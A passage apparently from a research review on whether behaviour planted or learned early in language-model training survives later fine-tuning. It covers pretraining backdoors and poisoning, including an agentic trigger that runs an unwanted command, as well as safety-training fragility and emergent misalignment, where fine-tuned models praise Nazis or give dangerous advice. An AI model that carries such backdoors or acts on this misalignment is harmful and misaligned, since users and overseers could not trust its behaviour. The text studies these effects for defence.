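Gibberish survived even when planted text made up only 0.001% of the corpus. The third behaviour shows that planted behaviour can survive without a rare trigger, because the bias appeared whenever a user asked about the relevant comparison. But each bias concerned one specific pair, such as two brands of printer, and post-training data probably contained little about those pairs.

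Harmful compliance was the only one of the four behaviours that the safety examples directly opposed, which fits the interference account. It's also possible that the models never learned it properly. The researchers could not measure compliance reliably before post-training, and afterwards the trigger often made the models write incoherent text. That incoherence shows the planted data still affected the models, but we can't tell how much of the intended behaviour the safety training removed.

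Souly and colleagues tested removal more directly with their language-switching models. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The trigger's success rate fell almost to zero, although the new examples didn't contain the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the behaviour in fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. The researchers did not claim that realistic post-training would work as well.

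More recent evidence suggests that harmful examples planted early may not fade. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a rule during pretraining that made an AI agent run an unwanted command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data.

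When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, and on 92.7% after reinforcement learning. This measure is lenient, since a model that ran the command in an average of 8% of attempts could score this high. Still, the later training stages hardly weakened the behaviour. The smallest model's figure after reinforcement learning was 13.1%, so the behaviour may survive more often in larger models.

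Rarity doesn't explain which triggers worked best. In the largest model, an odd string of characters reached only 10.5%, far below the ordinary-looking trigger. Part of the gap may come from the test prompts, which differed between the two triggers.

The format of the planted documents also mattered. Documents that stated the rule in prose led to the 92.7% figure, while documents that demonstrated it in conversations led to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations can overwrite a learned pattern of response without correcting a belief about what a situation requires. If that is right, the effects of stories and essays about how AI systems behave might last longer than the effects of demonstrations of the same behaviour. But the researchers planted the documents at random positions throughout pretraining, and they say it is unknown whether planting them in midtraining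 would change how long the behaviour lasts.

### Traces of training order

A model's activations can also carry information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger gave 16,000 historical figures made-up names, divided them into six groups, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about each group in turn. They trained linear probes to distinguish names in the first group from names in the last. The probes were more than 90% accurate on names left out of their training, compared with 50% for guessing.

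The researchers next trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. Telling the groups apart did not help the model fit this data, but probe accuracy fell only to about 63%. In a version with two groups, they also trained the model to report which group a name came from, and it was right about 80% of the time for new names. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal.

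The signal mainly reflects recency. When the researchers repeated an earlier group as a seventh round, its activations moved to the most recent end of the scale. The signal therefore doesn't show that the earliest training data has a special status. The signal for the timing of individual questions was much weaker, with a probe accuracy of about 60%, and it disappeared after mixed training. The experiments used only fine-tuning, but pretraining might also leave a trace of the order of its data. Such a trace might make an old behaviour easier to bring back. Studies of savings (faster relearning) in speech models and of earlier harmful fine-tuning could help show whether it does.

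### From triggers to values

A trigger rule links one narrow cue to one fixed response. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would be as durable. A value such as honesty has no single cue, and a model expresses it differently from one conversation to the next. Both the situations that call for it and the behaviour it produces overlap with ordinary training data, so later training can change when the model acts on the value and how it does so.

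But the overlap can also preserve a tendency. Later text that shows the same tendency produces gradients that point in a similar direction to those of the early examples, which reinforces what the model learned from them. The web contains plenty of insults and stories about treacherous AI, so later text might constantly reinforce an early tendency towards insults or treachery, while a tendency to refuse harmful requests might get little reinforcement before post-training. How long an early value lasts may then depend more on the data that follows it than on how early the model learned it.

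The biased comparisons are the planted behaviour closest to a value because they need no special trigger, while harmful compliance is closest in content. The biased comparisons survived post-training but harmful compliance did not, so even these two cases don't support a general rule. A better test would plant examples of a broad tendency in a single quarter of pretraining, as Wei and colleagues did with biographies, and measure the tendency at the end of pretraining and again after post-training.

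## Is behaviour learned early harder to remove by later fine-tuning?

Small language models retain a skill better through later fine-tuning if they first saw examples of it during pretraining. The evidence comes mostly from subjects such as music, and nobody appears to have run the same test on refusals or harmful compliance. Elasticity, a well-known theory of why safety training is fragile, concerns the amount of pretraining data, not its timing. Longer pretraining can even make a model easier to disrupt.

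### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare a fine-tuned model to a stretched spring, because further fine-tuning, even on a small dataset, tends to return it towards its behaviour after pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression theory.

1. A model that predicts text can also compress it. Storing a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. A lower loss therefore means better compression.
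2. A set of answers forms a tree, in which each branch is a possible next token and carries the share of answers that continue that way. A model of limited size can learn only the top layers of the tree.
3. A model trained on several datasets learns one combined tree. The weight of each branch is an average over the datasets D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub> and so on, in proportion to their sizes: p = (p<sub>1</sub>|D<sub>1</sub>| + p<sub>2</sub>|D<sub>2</sub>| + …) / (|D<sub>1</sub>| + |D<sub>2</sub>| + …).
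4. Let D<sub>1</sub> be the pretraining data, D<sub>2</sub> the much smaller safety data, and D<sub>3</sub> an even smaller dataset for further fine-tuning. Adding D<sub>3</sub> worsens the compression of both other datasets, but that of D<sub>2</sub> worsens roughly |D<sub>1</sub>|/|D<sub>2</sub>| times as fast.

If a model is pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and safety-trained on 300 million, the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger. Further fine-tuning could then undo much of the safety training while barely affecting how well the model predicts web text. The two datasets are like two springs hung end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. Both springs carry the same force, but the softer one, which represents the smaller safety dataset, stretches further.

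The derivation assumes that common and rare answers follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. It also doesn't prove that the model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour. The researchers infer that it does because the fit to the two datasets worsens at different speeds.

### Resistance and rebound

The researchers tested two predictions. One, called resistance, is that training a model back towards its earlier behaviour is easier than training it further forward. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones.

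Training backwards, from a later copy of the model to an earlier one, gave a lower loss than training forwards in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 from the second copy to the first and 0.202 from the first to the second. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on truthful answers.

This is weak evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, because answers from a less trained copy may be easier to predict. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would show how much of the difference comes from the answers themselves.

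Rebound means that the further fine-tuning has moved a model, the faster later fine-tuning reverses the change. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive reviews or safe answers started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The scores levelled off after the initial drop. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains rebound as a restoring force that is stronger when a model is further from its pretrained state.

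The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in copies of TinyLlama saved after more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

A pull towards pretraining can't be the full explanation, however. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that models whose behaviour had returned to its starting point still gave the text from their first fine-tuning a higher probability than the base model did.

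### Volume and time

The average in step 3 depends on the size of each dataset and not on their order, so it would be the same if safety training came before pretraining. Elasticity therefore can't predict whether harmful text from the first tenth of pretraining has a more lasting effect than the same text from the last tenth. It predicts that a behaviour is durable if a lot of data supports it. On this account, safety training is fragile because its dataset is small, and its coming late makes no difference.

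The TinyLlama comparison doesn't test timing either, because all three copies had seen the same early data and differed in how much training followed. The volume of data also doesn't fully determine what survives. Some rare planted triggers lasted through post-training, though they should have been among the first things to disappear if only volume mattered.

### Mixing the target data into pretraining

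*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to testing the effect of timing. The researchers trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. They first pretrained the models on web text, using about 10 billion tokens for the small models and 20 billion for the large ones. Post-training then taught each model a target skill, either from texts about music or from instructions with answers. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task and measured how much of the target skill remained. The unrelated task used either chemistry texts or whichever of the music and instruction data had not been used in post-training.

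The researchers varied how much of the target data the model also saw during pretraining, from none to one full pass. In the first experiment with the small models, they used 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music text. They continued post-training until the loss on new music text stopped improving, then fine-tuned every model on chemistry in the same way.

Right after post-training, models with and without early exposure predicted music text almost equally well. After the chemistry fine-tuning, models that had seen more music text in pretraining had lower loss on it. A developer who tested the models only before release would have missed this difference. The paper presents these losses only in charts, with scales that run from about 1.4 to 2.4 in *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), a thesis version of the study.

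In that experiment, the models with early exposure had also seen more music in total. To remove this advantage, Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which every model saw each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. For example, with a total of 300 million music tokens, one model saw a quarter of them (75 million) mixed into the web text during pretraining and the other 225 million in post-training.

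Moving music into pretraining now made the model worse at music right after post-training, but it still lowered the loss on music after the chemistry fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that an intermediate split is best. This is somewhat doubtful, because they also say that retention kept improving as the share in pretraining rose, which would make a full move to pretraining best for retention. An intermediate split is clearly best only for a developer who also cares about performance right after post-training.

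Every model in the second experiment had seen the same web text and the same music, so the combined tree in the elasticity argument was identical for all of them. They still differed in how much they retained, so the timing of the data must matter as well as its amount. A simple recency effect would produce the opposite pattern, since the data furthest from the end of training lasted best.

But "early" here means mixed into web text throughout pretraining. No model was trained on the music only in the first half of pretraining or only in the second, so the benefit could come from mixing the music with other text instead of from training on it earlier.

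### How general is the benefit?

The researchers tried many settings for post-training and for the final fine-tuning, then compared the best trade-offs between old and new skills that each type of pretraining allowed. In the small models, early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of target skill and later task. In the 1-billion-parameter models, it helped for music but made no noticeable difference to how well the model retained what it had learned from FLAN, an older instruction dataset. It helped with Tulu 3, a newer collection that includes some safety examples.

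Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave a further improvement when used in post-training. Mixing some web text into post-training helped the small models but hardly changed retention in the large ones.

They also fine-tuned OLMo-2, a public model with 7 billion parameters, on 52 million tokens of chemistry. Among post-training examples the model had learned equally well, it forgot those already familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as the others. This fits the idea that early exposure protects a skill, but the familiar examples may resemble more of the pretraining corpus, in which case the amount of exposure would explain the result rather than its timing.

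In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They repeated 300 million tokens of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs throughout pretraining and then fine-tuned on the same material. Early exposure lowered the final loss on new texts from these subjects by 0.8% to 2.0%, and the models forgot less of their general knowledge. Mixing general text into fine-tuning did not make up for a lack of early exposure.

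One comparison by Baek and colleagues favours later exposure. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding them in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than repeating them from the start. They attribute the difference to overfitting from too many repetitions. However, the late mixture and one of the mixtures used from the start both included 200 million tokens of music in total (1% of 20 billion and 0.1% of 200 billion), so the later position seems to have helped by itself. But this test measured how well the models had learned music, not how much they retained after learning something else.

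### An explanation from linear networks

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network, a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The network learns a list of features, each with a strength. Some features serve only the target skill. Others are shared with web text and the later task, but the three tasks require them at different strengths.

Such a network learns strong features first. Gradient descent changes a feature in proportion to its current strength, so a feature at zero stays at zero. If the target skill needs a feature of strength β and makes up a share α of pretraining, the feature has an effective strength of αβ. When αβ is large enough, the network learns the feature during pretraining, and post-training can build on it. Without early exposure, the feature is still at zero, so post-training has to adjust the shared features instead.

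Training on the later task then changes those shared features again, which makes the model worse at the skill. It does not change the skill's own feature, because the later task's data never activates that feature and so produces no gradient for it.

The formal proof has a gap because two of its assumptions contradict each other. The first is that the target skill needs the shared features at strengths more than 2β above their pretraining values. This makes the average strength of the shared features in the mixed data more than 2αβ, since that average is at least α times the strength the target skill needs. The second assumption is that the same average is less than αβ. The mechanism is still plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Real networks can also learn new features during post-training, which the network in the proof can't do by design.

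### From music to refusals

These experiments measured skills, mostly as the loss on held-out text. A tendency such as refusing harmful requests would benefit in the same way only if it had its own features and later training did not change them. Benign fine-tuning on mathematics problems, for example, might not change them, since those problems rarely involve harmful requests. Harmful re-exposure does use such requests, so it would activate the refusal features and change them directly.

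On this account, early safety material should protect against benign fine-tuning much better than against harmful re-exposure. Earlier results fit that prediction. Safety material in pretraining lowered attack success rates after fine-tuning on GSM8K, while documents about aligned AI gave no consistent protection when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on risky advice. But the uneven results for safety start times show that starting earlier doesn't always help.

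By the same reasoning, safety training would leave in place any harmful tendency that its examples don't activate, as post-training seems to have done with the planted product biases. The size of the effect could differ between harmful tendencies and music text, because a small change in probabilities can turn a refusal into compliance, whereas the loss on music text changes gradually.

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a tendency in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. They trained small transformers on artificial sentences about people, with rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". For some models, 40% of the sentences broke a rule throughout pretraining. For others, the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%, so they saw about as many rule-breaking sentences in total. They then fine-tuned all the models on sentences that followed the rules.

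After fine-tuning, both groups almost never broke a rule in sentences they generated freely. But when a prompt set up a particular rule, the models that had started with mostly rule-following sentences gave less probability to endings that broke it. Each group had 20 models, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain this. Training on good examples first and bad ones later therefore worked better than training on a constant mixture, even though the bad examples came right before fine-tuning.

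Bruijns and colleagues found a possible reason in a second toy task, in which a model copies either the first or the last item of a string. When one task dominated early training, the model learned the two tasks in largely separate parts of the network. Disabling the second layer's attention block reduced accuracy on first-item copying to 2% but left last-item copying at 99%. After equal training on both tasks, disabling the same block reduced accuracy on both. Training such a model to refuse one task also made it wrongly refuse the other much more often.

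This result seems to conflict with the benefit of mixing music into web text, but music made up at most about 3% of that mixture. Both results may depend on giving a skill its own part of the network. Neither study tested whether models resist re-exposure to harmful data.

### Longer pretraining and fragile models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where longer pretraining made a model's abilities less robust to fine-tuning, which is evidence against the idea that early learning is always the most durable. They took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more data performed better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the copy trained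 on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several reasoning benchmarks. This put it at roughly the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model with up to 3 trillion tokens.

Adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of smaller models made them worse at predicting web text, and the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

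Springer and colleagues also use a two-layer linear network to explain the effect. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also raises the loss caused by noise by 2dγ²σ, where γ² is the variance of the noise and d is the width of the network. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 improves the noisy model, because it lowers the loss by 4 and adds only 1. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 makes the noisy model worse, because it lowers the loss by 0.09 and adds 0.15. The network learns weak features last, so after some point more pretraining makes the noisy model worse.

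Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. They focus on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward around the trained parameters. Moving the parameters a distance r in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hr², so doubling the curvature doubles the increase in loss from the same move.

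In plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore allows ten times as much sharpness. Language models are trained with more complicated algorithms, and there is only indirect evidence that the rule holds for them.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) found that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained with a constant learning rate rather than a decaying one. This held even after very long pretraining, although the constant-rate models could look worse before fine-tuning.

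The final learning rate can't fully explain the fragility, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their smaller models and still found that those trained longer were more fragile. However, longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, which may allow more sharpness to build up.

### Fitting the results together

Ji and colleagues studied elasticity by measuring how quickly a model loses what fine-tuning added, while Springer and colleagues studied overtraining by measuring how much fine-tuning damages what pretraining taught. If a model is more sensitive to changes in its weights, the same update could cause more of both kinds of forgetting. The faster rebound in later TinyLlama checkpoints may therefore come from this sensitivity rather than from a stronger pull towards the pretraining data.

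The spring analogy and the experiments with small models conflict on one point. In the analogy, a larger pretraining corpus is a stiffer spring, so further fine-tuning should disturb the model's fit to web text less. In the experiments, fine-tuning disturbed that fit more when the pretraining corpus was larger. The analogy leaves out the path the optimiser took to its final parameters, which seems to matter.

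The findings on early exposure and overtraining are easier to reconcile. Early exposure affects which features a skill relies on, and the length and learning rate of pretraining affect how much an update damages those features. A skill's features might therefore be well protected in a model that is fragile overall. But Feng and colleagues pretrained their 1-billion-parameter models on only about 20 tokens per parameter, while overtraining appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. The protection that early exposure provides could shrink or disappear in models trained that long.

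## Does a harmful phase leave a trace after safety fine-tuning?

Safety training can hide the effects of earlier harmful training without fully removing them. In one experiment, models refused nearly every harmful request after the same safety training, whether or not they had first trained on harmful answers. But at two of three model sizes, those that had trained on harmful answers started complying again sooner. This experiment compared harmful training with none, so it did not test whether order matters. Studies that come closer to testing order mostly find that later data has the stronger effect.

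### Two training histories

Yang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes: 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The first copy received safety training on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The second copy first trained on the same requests with answers that complied, then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies had an average attack success rate below 0.5% at every size on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful compliance.

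The researchers next trained every model on up to 1,000 harmful answers and tested it after each 200. To measure the effect of the earlier harmful phase, they subtracted one model's gain from re-exposure from the other's:

H(q) = G(M<sub>exposed</sub>, q) − G(M<sub>direct</sub>, q),

where G is the rise in attack success rate after q harmful examples, as defined earlier. With 200 examples, the exposed 4-billion-parameter model went from 0.0% to 44.8% and the direct one from 0.2% to 32.9%, so H(200) is 44.8 − 32.7, or 12.1 percentage points. The table gives means over three training runs, with standard deviations for the attack success rates.

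| Parameters | Direct, after 200 | Exposed, after 200 | H(200) | H(400) | H(600) | H(800) | H(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5 ± 1.7% | 25.4 ± 1.9% | 6.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 billion | 32.9 ± 2.7% | 44.8 ± 1.3% | 12.1 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 billion | 43.3 ± 7.2% | 47.3 ± 7.9% | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

At 4 billion parameters, the harmful phase made compliance return faster but did not change the level it reached. The exposed model had reached its plateau by the first test, while the direct model needed 800 examples to reach 43.6%. At 7 billion, it is hard to tell whether the harmful phase had any effect. With three runs and spreads of 7 or 8 points, the difference after 200 examples has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the difference. The difference stayed positive in every later test, but those tests followed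 the same few models, so they add little evidence.

### Missing controls

The exposed models had also trained for longer. No control group trained for equally long on harmless data, such as 1,000 detailed answers to ordinary questions, before safety training. Like the harmful phase, such training would teach a model to follow instructions and write long, helpful answers, which might be enough to make it comply sooner when later trained on harmful examples.

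The harmful phase also updated the model's parameters many more times than the safety phase. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate for both, but batches of 4 examples for harmful training and 64 for safety training, so 1,000 examples produced 250 updates in the harmful phase and only about 16 in the safety phase. The safety phase therefore had much less opportunity to reverse the harmful phase's changes, and the trace might be fainter after longer safety training.

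The re-exposure data also seems to be the same 1,000 harmful answers used in the first phase. The HarmBench requests were different, so the effect goes beyond reciting memorised answers. But re-exposure to new examples would be needed to tell how much of the faster return comes from a general tendency to comply and how much from familiarity with the original answers.

Even with these controls, the two histories would differ in how much harmful data they contain. A test of timing could give one group the harmful examples in a block before the safety examples, and the other group both sets shuffled together. Both groups would then go through the same final safety phase before re-exposure.

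### Hazardous words behind a refusal

Yang and colleagues also looked for a trace inside the safety-trained models before re-exposing them. Their probe works in four steps.

1. It records the model's activations at four points in its answer to a harmful request.
2. It translates the activations at each layer into a ranking of vocabulary items and keeps the top 20. The translation uses a Jacobian lens, a linear map that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final one.
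3. Another language model judges whether each item names something concrete and relevant to the request, and whether it is a harmful goal, a means to one, or something else, such as a warning.
4. The probe counts the harmful goals and means, and averages the counts over the four points and over layers from 45% to 90% of the way through the network.

In one example, a model refused a request, but "phishing" still appeared in 5 of its 72 lists. After 200 harmful examples, the model answered the same request and used the word.

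The exposed models averaged 0.07 to 0.11 more hazardous words per 20-word list than the direct models, or one extra word in every 9 to 15 lists. The difference was negative in only 3 of 24 combinations of model size and type of harm. Its size depended heavily on how it was measured. In a check on one run per model size, a simpler method that skips the fitted map found no difference in the smallest model and a smaller difference in the others. Using a single map for both exposed and direct models raised the difference to as much as 0.30.

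Some of this difference may come from the wording of the refusals, because the researchers took each readout while the model processed its own answer, and those answers could differ. The readout also doesn't show that accessible hazardous concepts cause the faster return. An experiment could test this by suppressing those concepts and then repeating the re-exposure.

### The same text in two orders

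Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made the comparison that DANGERLENS lacks, but they varied the text at the end of pretraining. They took a copy of OLMo-2-1B that had seen 49 billion tokens and trained six versions of it, each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text included harmful scenarios, drafts of unsafe answers and critiques of those drafts. All six versions then received the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal.

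At that point, the web and safety versions differed by only about one percentage point on refusals, general ability and instruction following. All the versions then went through DPO on general preference data, which lowered the web version's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety version's by 24.0. The other four versions gained little or no protection. The web and safety versions also diverged when the researchers trained them with reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety.

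Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by training two more versions on 500 million tokens of web text and 500 million of safety text, in opposite orders. Only the version trained on the safety text last had the protection. Both had seen the same material, so the amount of data can't explain this recency effect.

The effect almost disappeared when the final window was only a few ten-thousandths the size of the preceding training, so a fully trained model might need a final window of far more than 500 million tokens. The three repetitions covered only the stages after pretraining, so each version comes from a single run of its final window. The later training was harmless, so the result doesn't show whether late safety text protects a model against further training on harmful data.

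Like DANGERLENS, this experiment shows that models with nearly identical behaviour can respond differently to the same later training. But harmful material made refusals more durable here and less durable in DANGERLENS. The most obvious difference is that the safety text included criticism of its unsafe answers, while Yang and colleagues presented theirs as correct.

The recency effect seems to conflict with the music experiments of Feng and colleagues, in which models retained what they learned better when some of the data was moved from post-training into pretraining. But Feng and colleagues mixed the music data throughout pretraining, while Lu and colleagues swapped the order of two blocks of data near the end. The effect of a small amount of data spread through a long stage may last, even if the effect of a single block does not last once another block follows it.

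### The order of post-training stages

Two studies ran their post-training stages in both orders and compared the results. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained one model per order. One stage taught the model not to guess when a question about social groups lacks the information needed to answer it. The other taught it to include required warnings when discussing investments.

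| Last stage | Declined to guess | Gave a stereotyped answer | Included required warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment warnings | 91.8% | 7.6% | 95.6% |
| Not guessing | 97.0% | 2.7% | 89.3% |

Each behaviour was stronger when its own stage came last. The 4.8-point gap in stereotyped answers was about three times the spread Han found after retraining one stage with different random seeds. Han still declines to name order as the cause, because each order was run only once. Neither stage contained harmful demonstrations, so the result concerns the order of stages in general.

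*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports an average score of 86.25% when training for harmlessness came before training for helpfulness, and 82.09% for the reverse order. The paper describes the scores as comparable.

The order of training data may matter less when safety examples are repeated throughout training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B on several tasks while replaying examples from a store of 500 harmful and harmless requests. Across five task orders, the attack success rate stayed between 6.2% and 8.3%. Lowering the harmful share of the store from 70% to 50% raised the rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, so the content of the replayed examples probably mattered at least as much as task order.

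### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Other evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Tice and colleagues also produced by fine-tuning their models on risky advice. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. GPT-4o had already received safety training, so the harmful phase came second. Follow-up studies added a benign phase after the harmful one.

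In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Only 35 further training steps, each with four examples of secure code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level after 180 steps. Retraining on good health advice stopped most of the broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code had caused, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

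Wang and colleagues attribute the broad misbehaviour to characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, and found one that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. This feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. If training on insecure code mainly makes an existing character more active, a few good examples may be enough to reverse this.

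The feature could also reveal bad training data before the model's behaviour did. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. The researchers advise developers to prioritise checking data near the end of training. But they didn't compare bad data at different points in training, so their advice relies on late fine-tuning having a strong effect in general.

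The content of the benign data seems to matter little. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made models misaligned by training them on bad answers in twelve combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. Training on good answers from almost any combination then brought misalignment close to zero, regardless of which combination had caused it.

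The researchers also tested exposure during pretraining, using a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each task had two valid answers, and the researchers labelled one of them misaligned. They pretrained the model, taught it to give the aligned answers everywhere, and then trained it on misaligned answers in one narrow area. On a hard task, the misalignment spread further when pretraining had contained a larger share of misaligned answers, so some effect of pretraining survived the alignment stage. However, the researchers varied only the amount of misaligned data, not when it appeared in pretraining.

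Models may recover quickly partly because many of them learn the broad misbehaviour only weakly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and in most cases stopping the fine-tuning early avoided it. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, good behaviour disappeared as quickly as bad, and both changes were rapid however long the first stage lasted.

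### Repeated harmful and safe phases

If a harmful phase left a lasting weakness, a second one should misalign the model faster. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first seemed to find the opposite. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the second risky phase barely raised it again.

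The protection against renewed misalignment depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, they could misalign the model again. Testing for a trace requires knowing whether the second risky phase then misaligned the model faster than the first, but the published results don't establish this.

The harmless control would also be useful in DANGERLENS because refusals tend to be shorter than answers that grant a request. The harmful phase may therefore have taught the exposed models a preference for long answers as well as a willingness to help with harm. A harmless phase with answers of the same length would separate the two.

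### Mixed and sequential training

Standard tests can miss harmful effects that remain after a benign phase. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) compared two schedules for fine-tuning on the same insecure code and harmless conversations. They either mixed the two in a single run or trained first on the code and then on up to 10,000 conversations. They asked eight open questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which makes the prompt resemble the code data.

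| Schedule for GPT-4o | Misaligned without the coding instruction | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | close to zero | 0.41% |

All three models looked safe on ordinary questions. With the coding instruction, the mixed models gave misaligned answers more than fifty times as often as the model trained on the harmless data last. The share of insecure code doesn't explain this difference, because the 6,000 code examples made up about 38% of the sequential training, well within the range of the mixtures. The likelier explanation is that mixed training keeps reinforcing the link between code and bad behaviour until the end, while a final harmless phase weakens it even though its conversations aren't about code.

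The sequential schedule still left a small trace. With the coding instruction, the sequentially trained model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave none in this test. The researchers did not retrain either model on insecure code, so it is unknown which would become broadly misaligned again first.

The result from mixed data is more relevant to pretraining, where harmful text usually appears among harmless text. It suggests that a model can connect bad behaviour with the kind of document it appeared in. In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

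### Instructions that accompany harmful examples

Developers can also change what a model learns from harmful examples without moving or removing them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then tested the model without it. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in all-capitals Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals.

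They used the same method against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect, so the effect depends on the instruction's meaning.

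Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes the model's default behaviour less because the instruction to be malicious already makes harmful answers more likely. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that instructions work better if they bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training.

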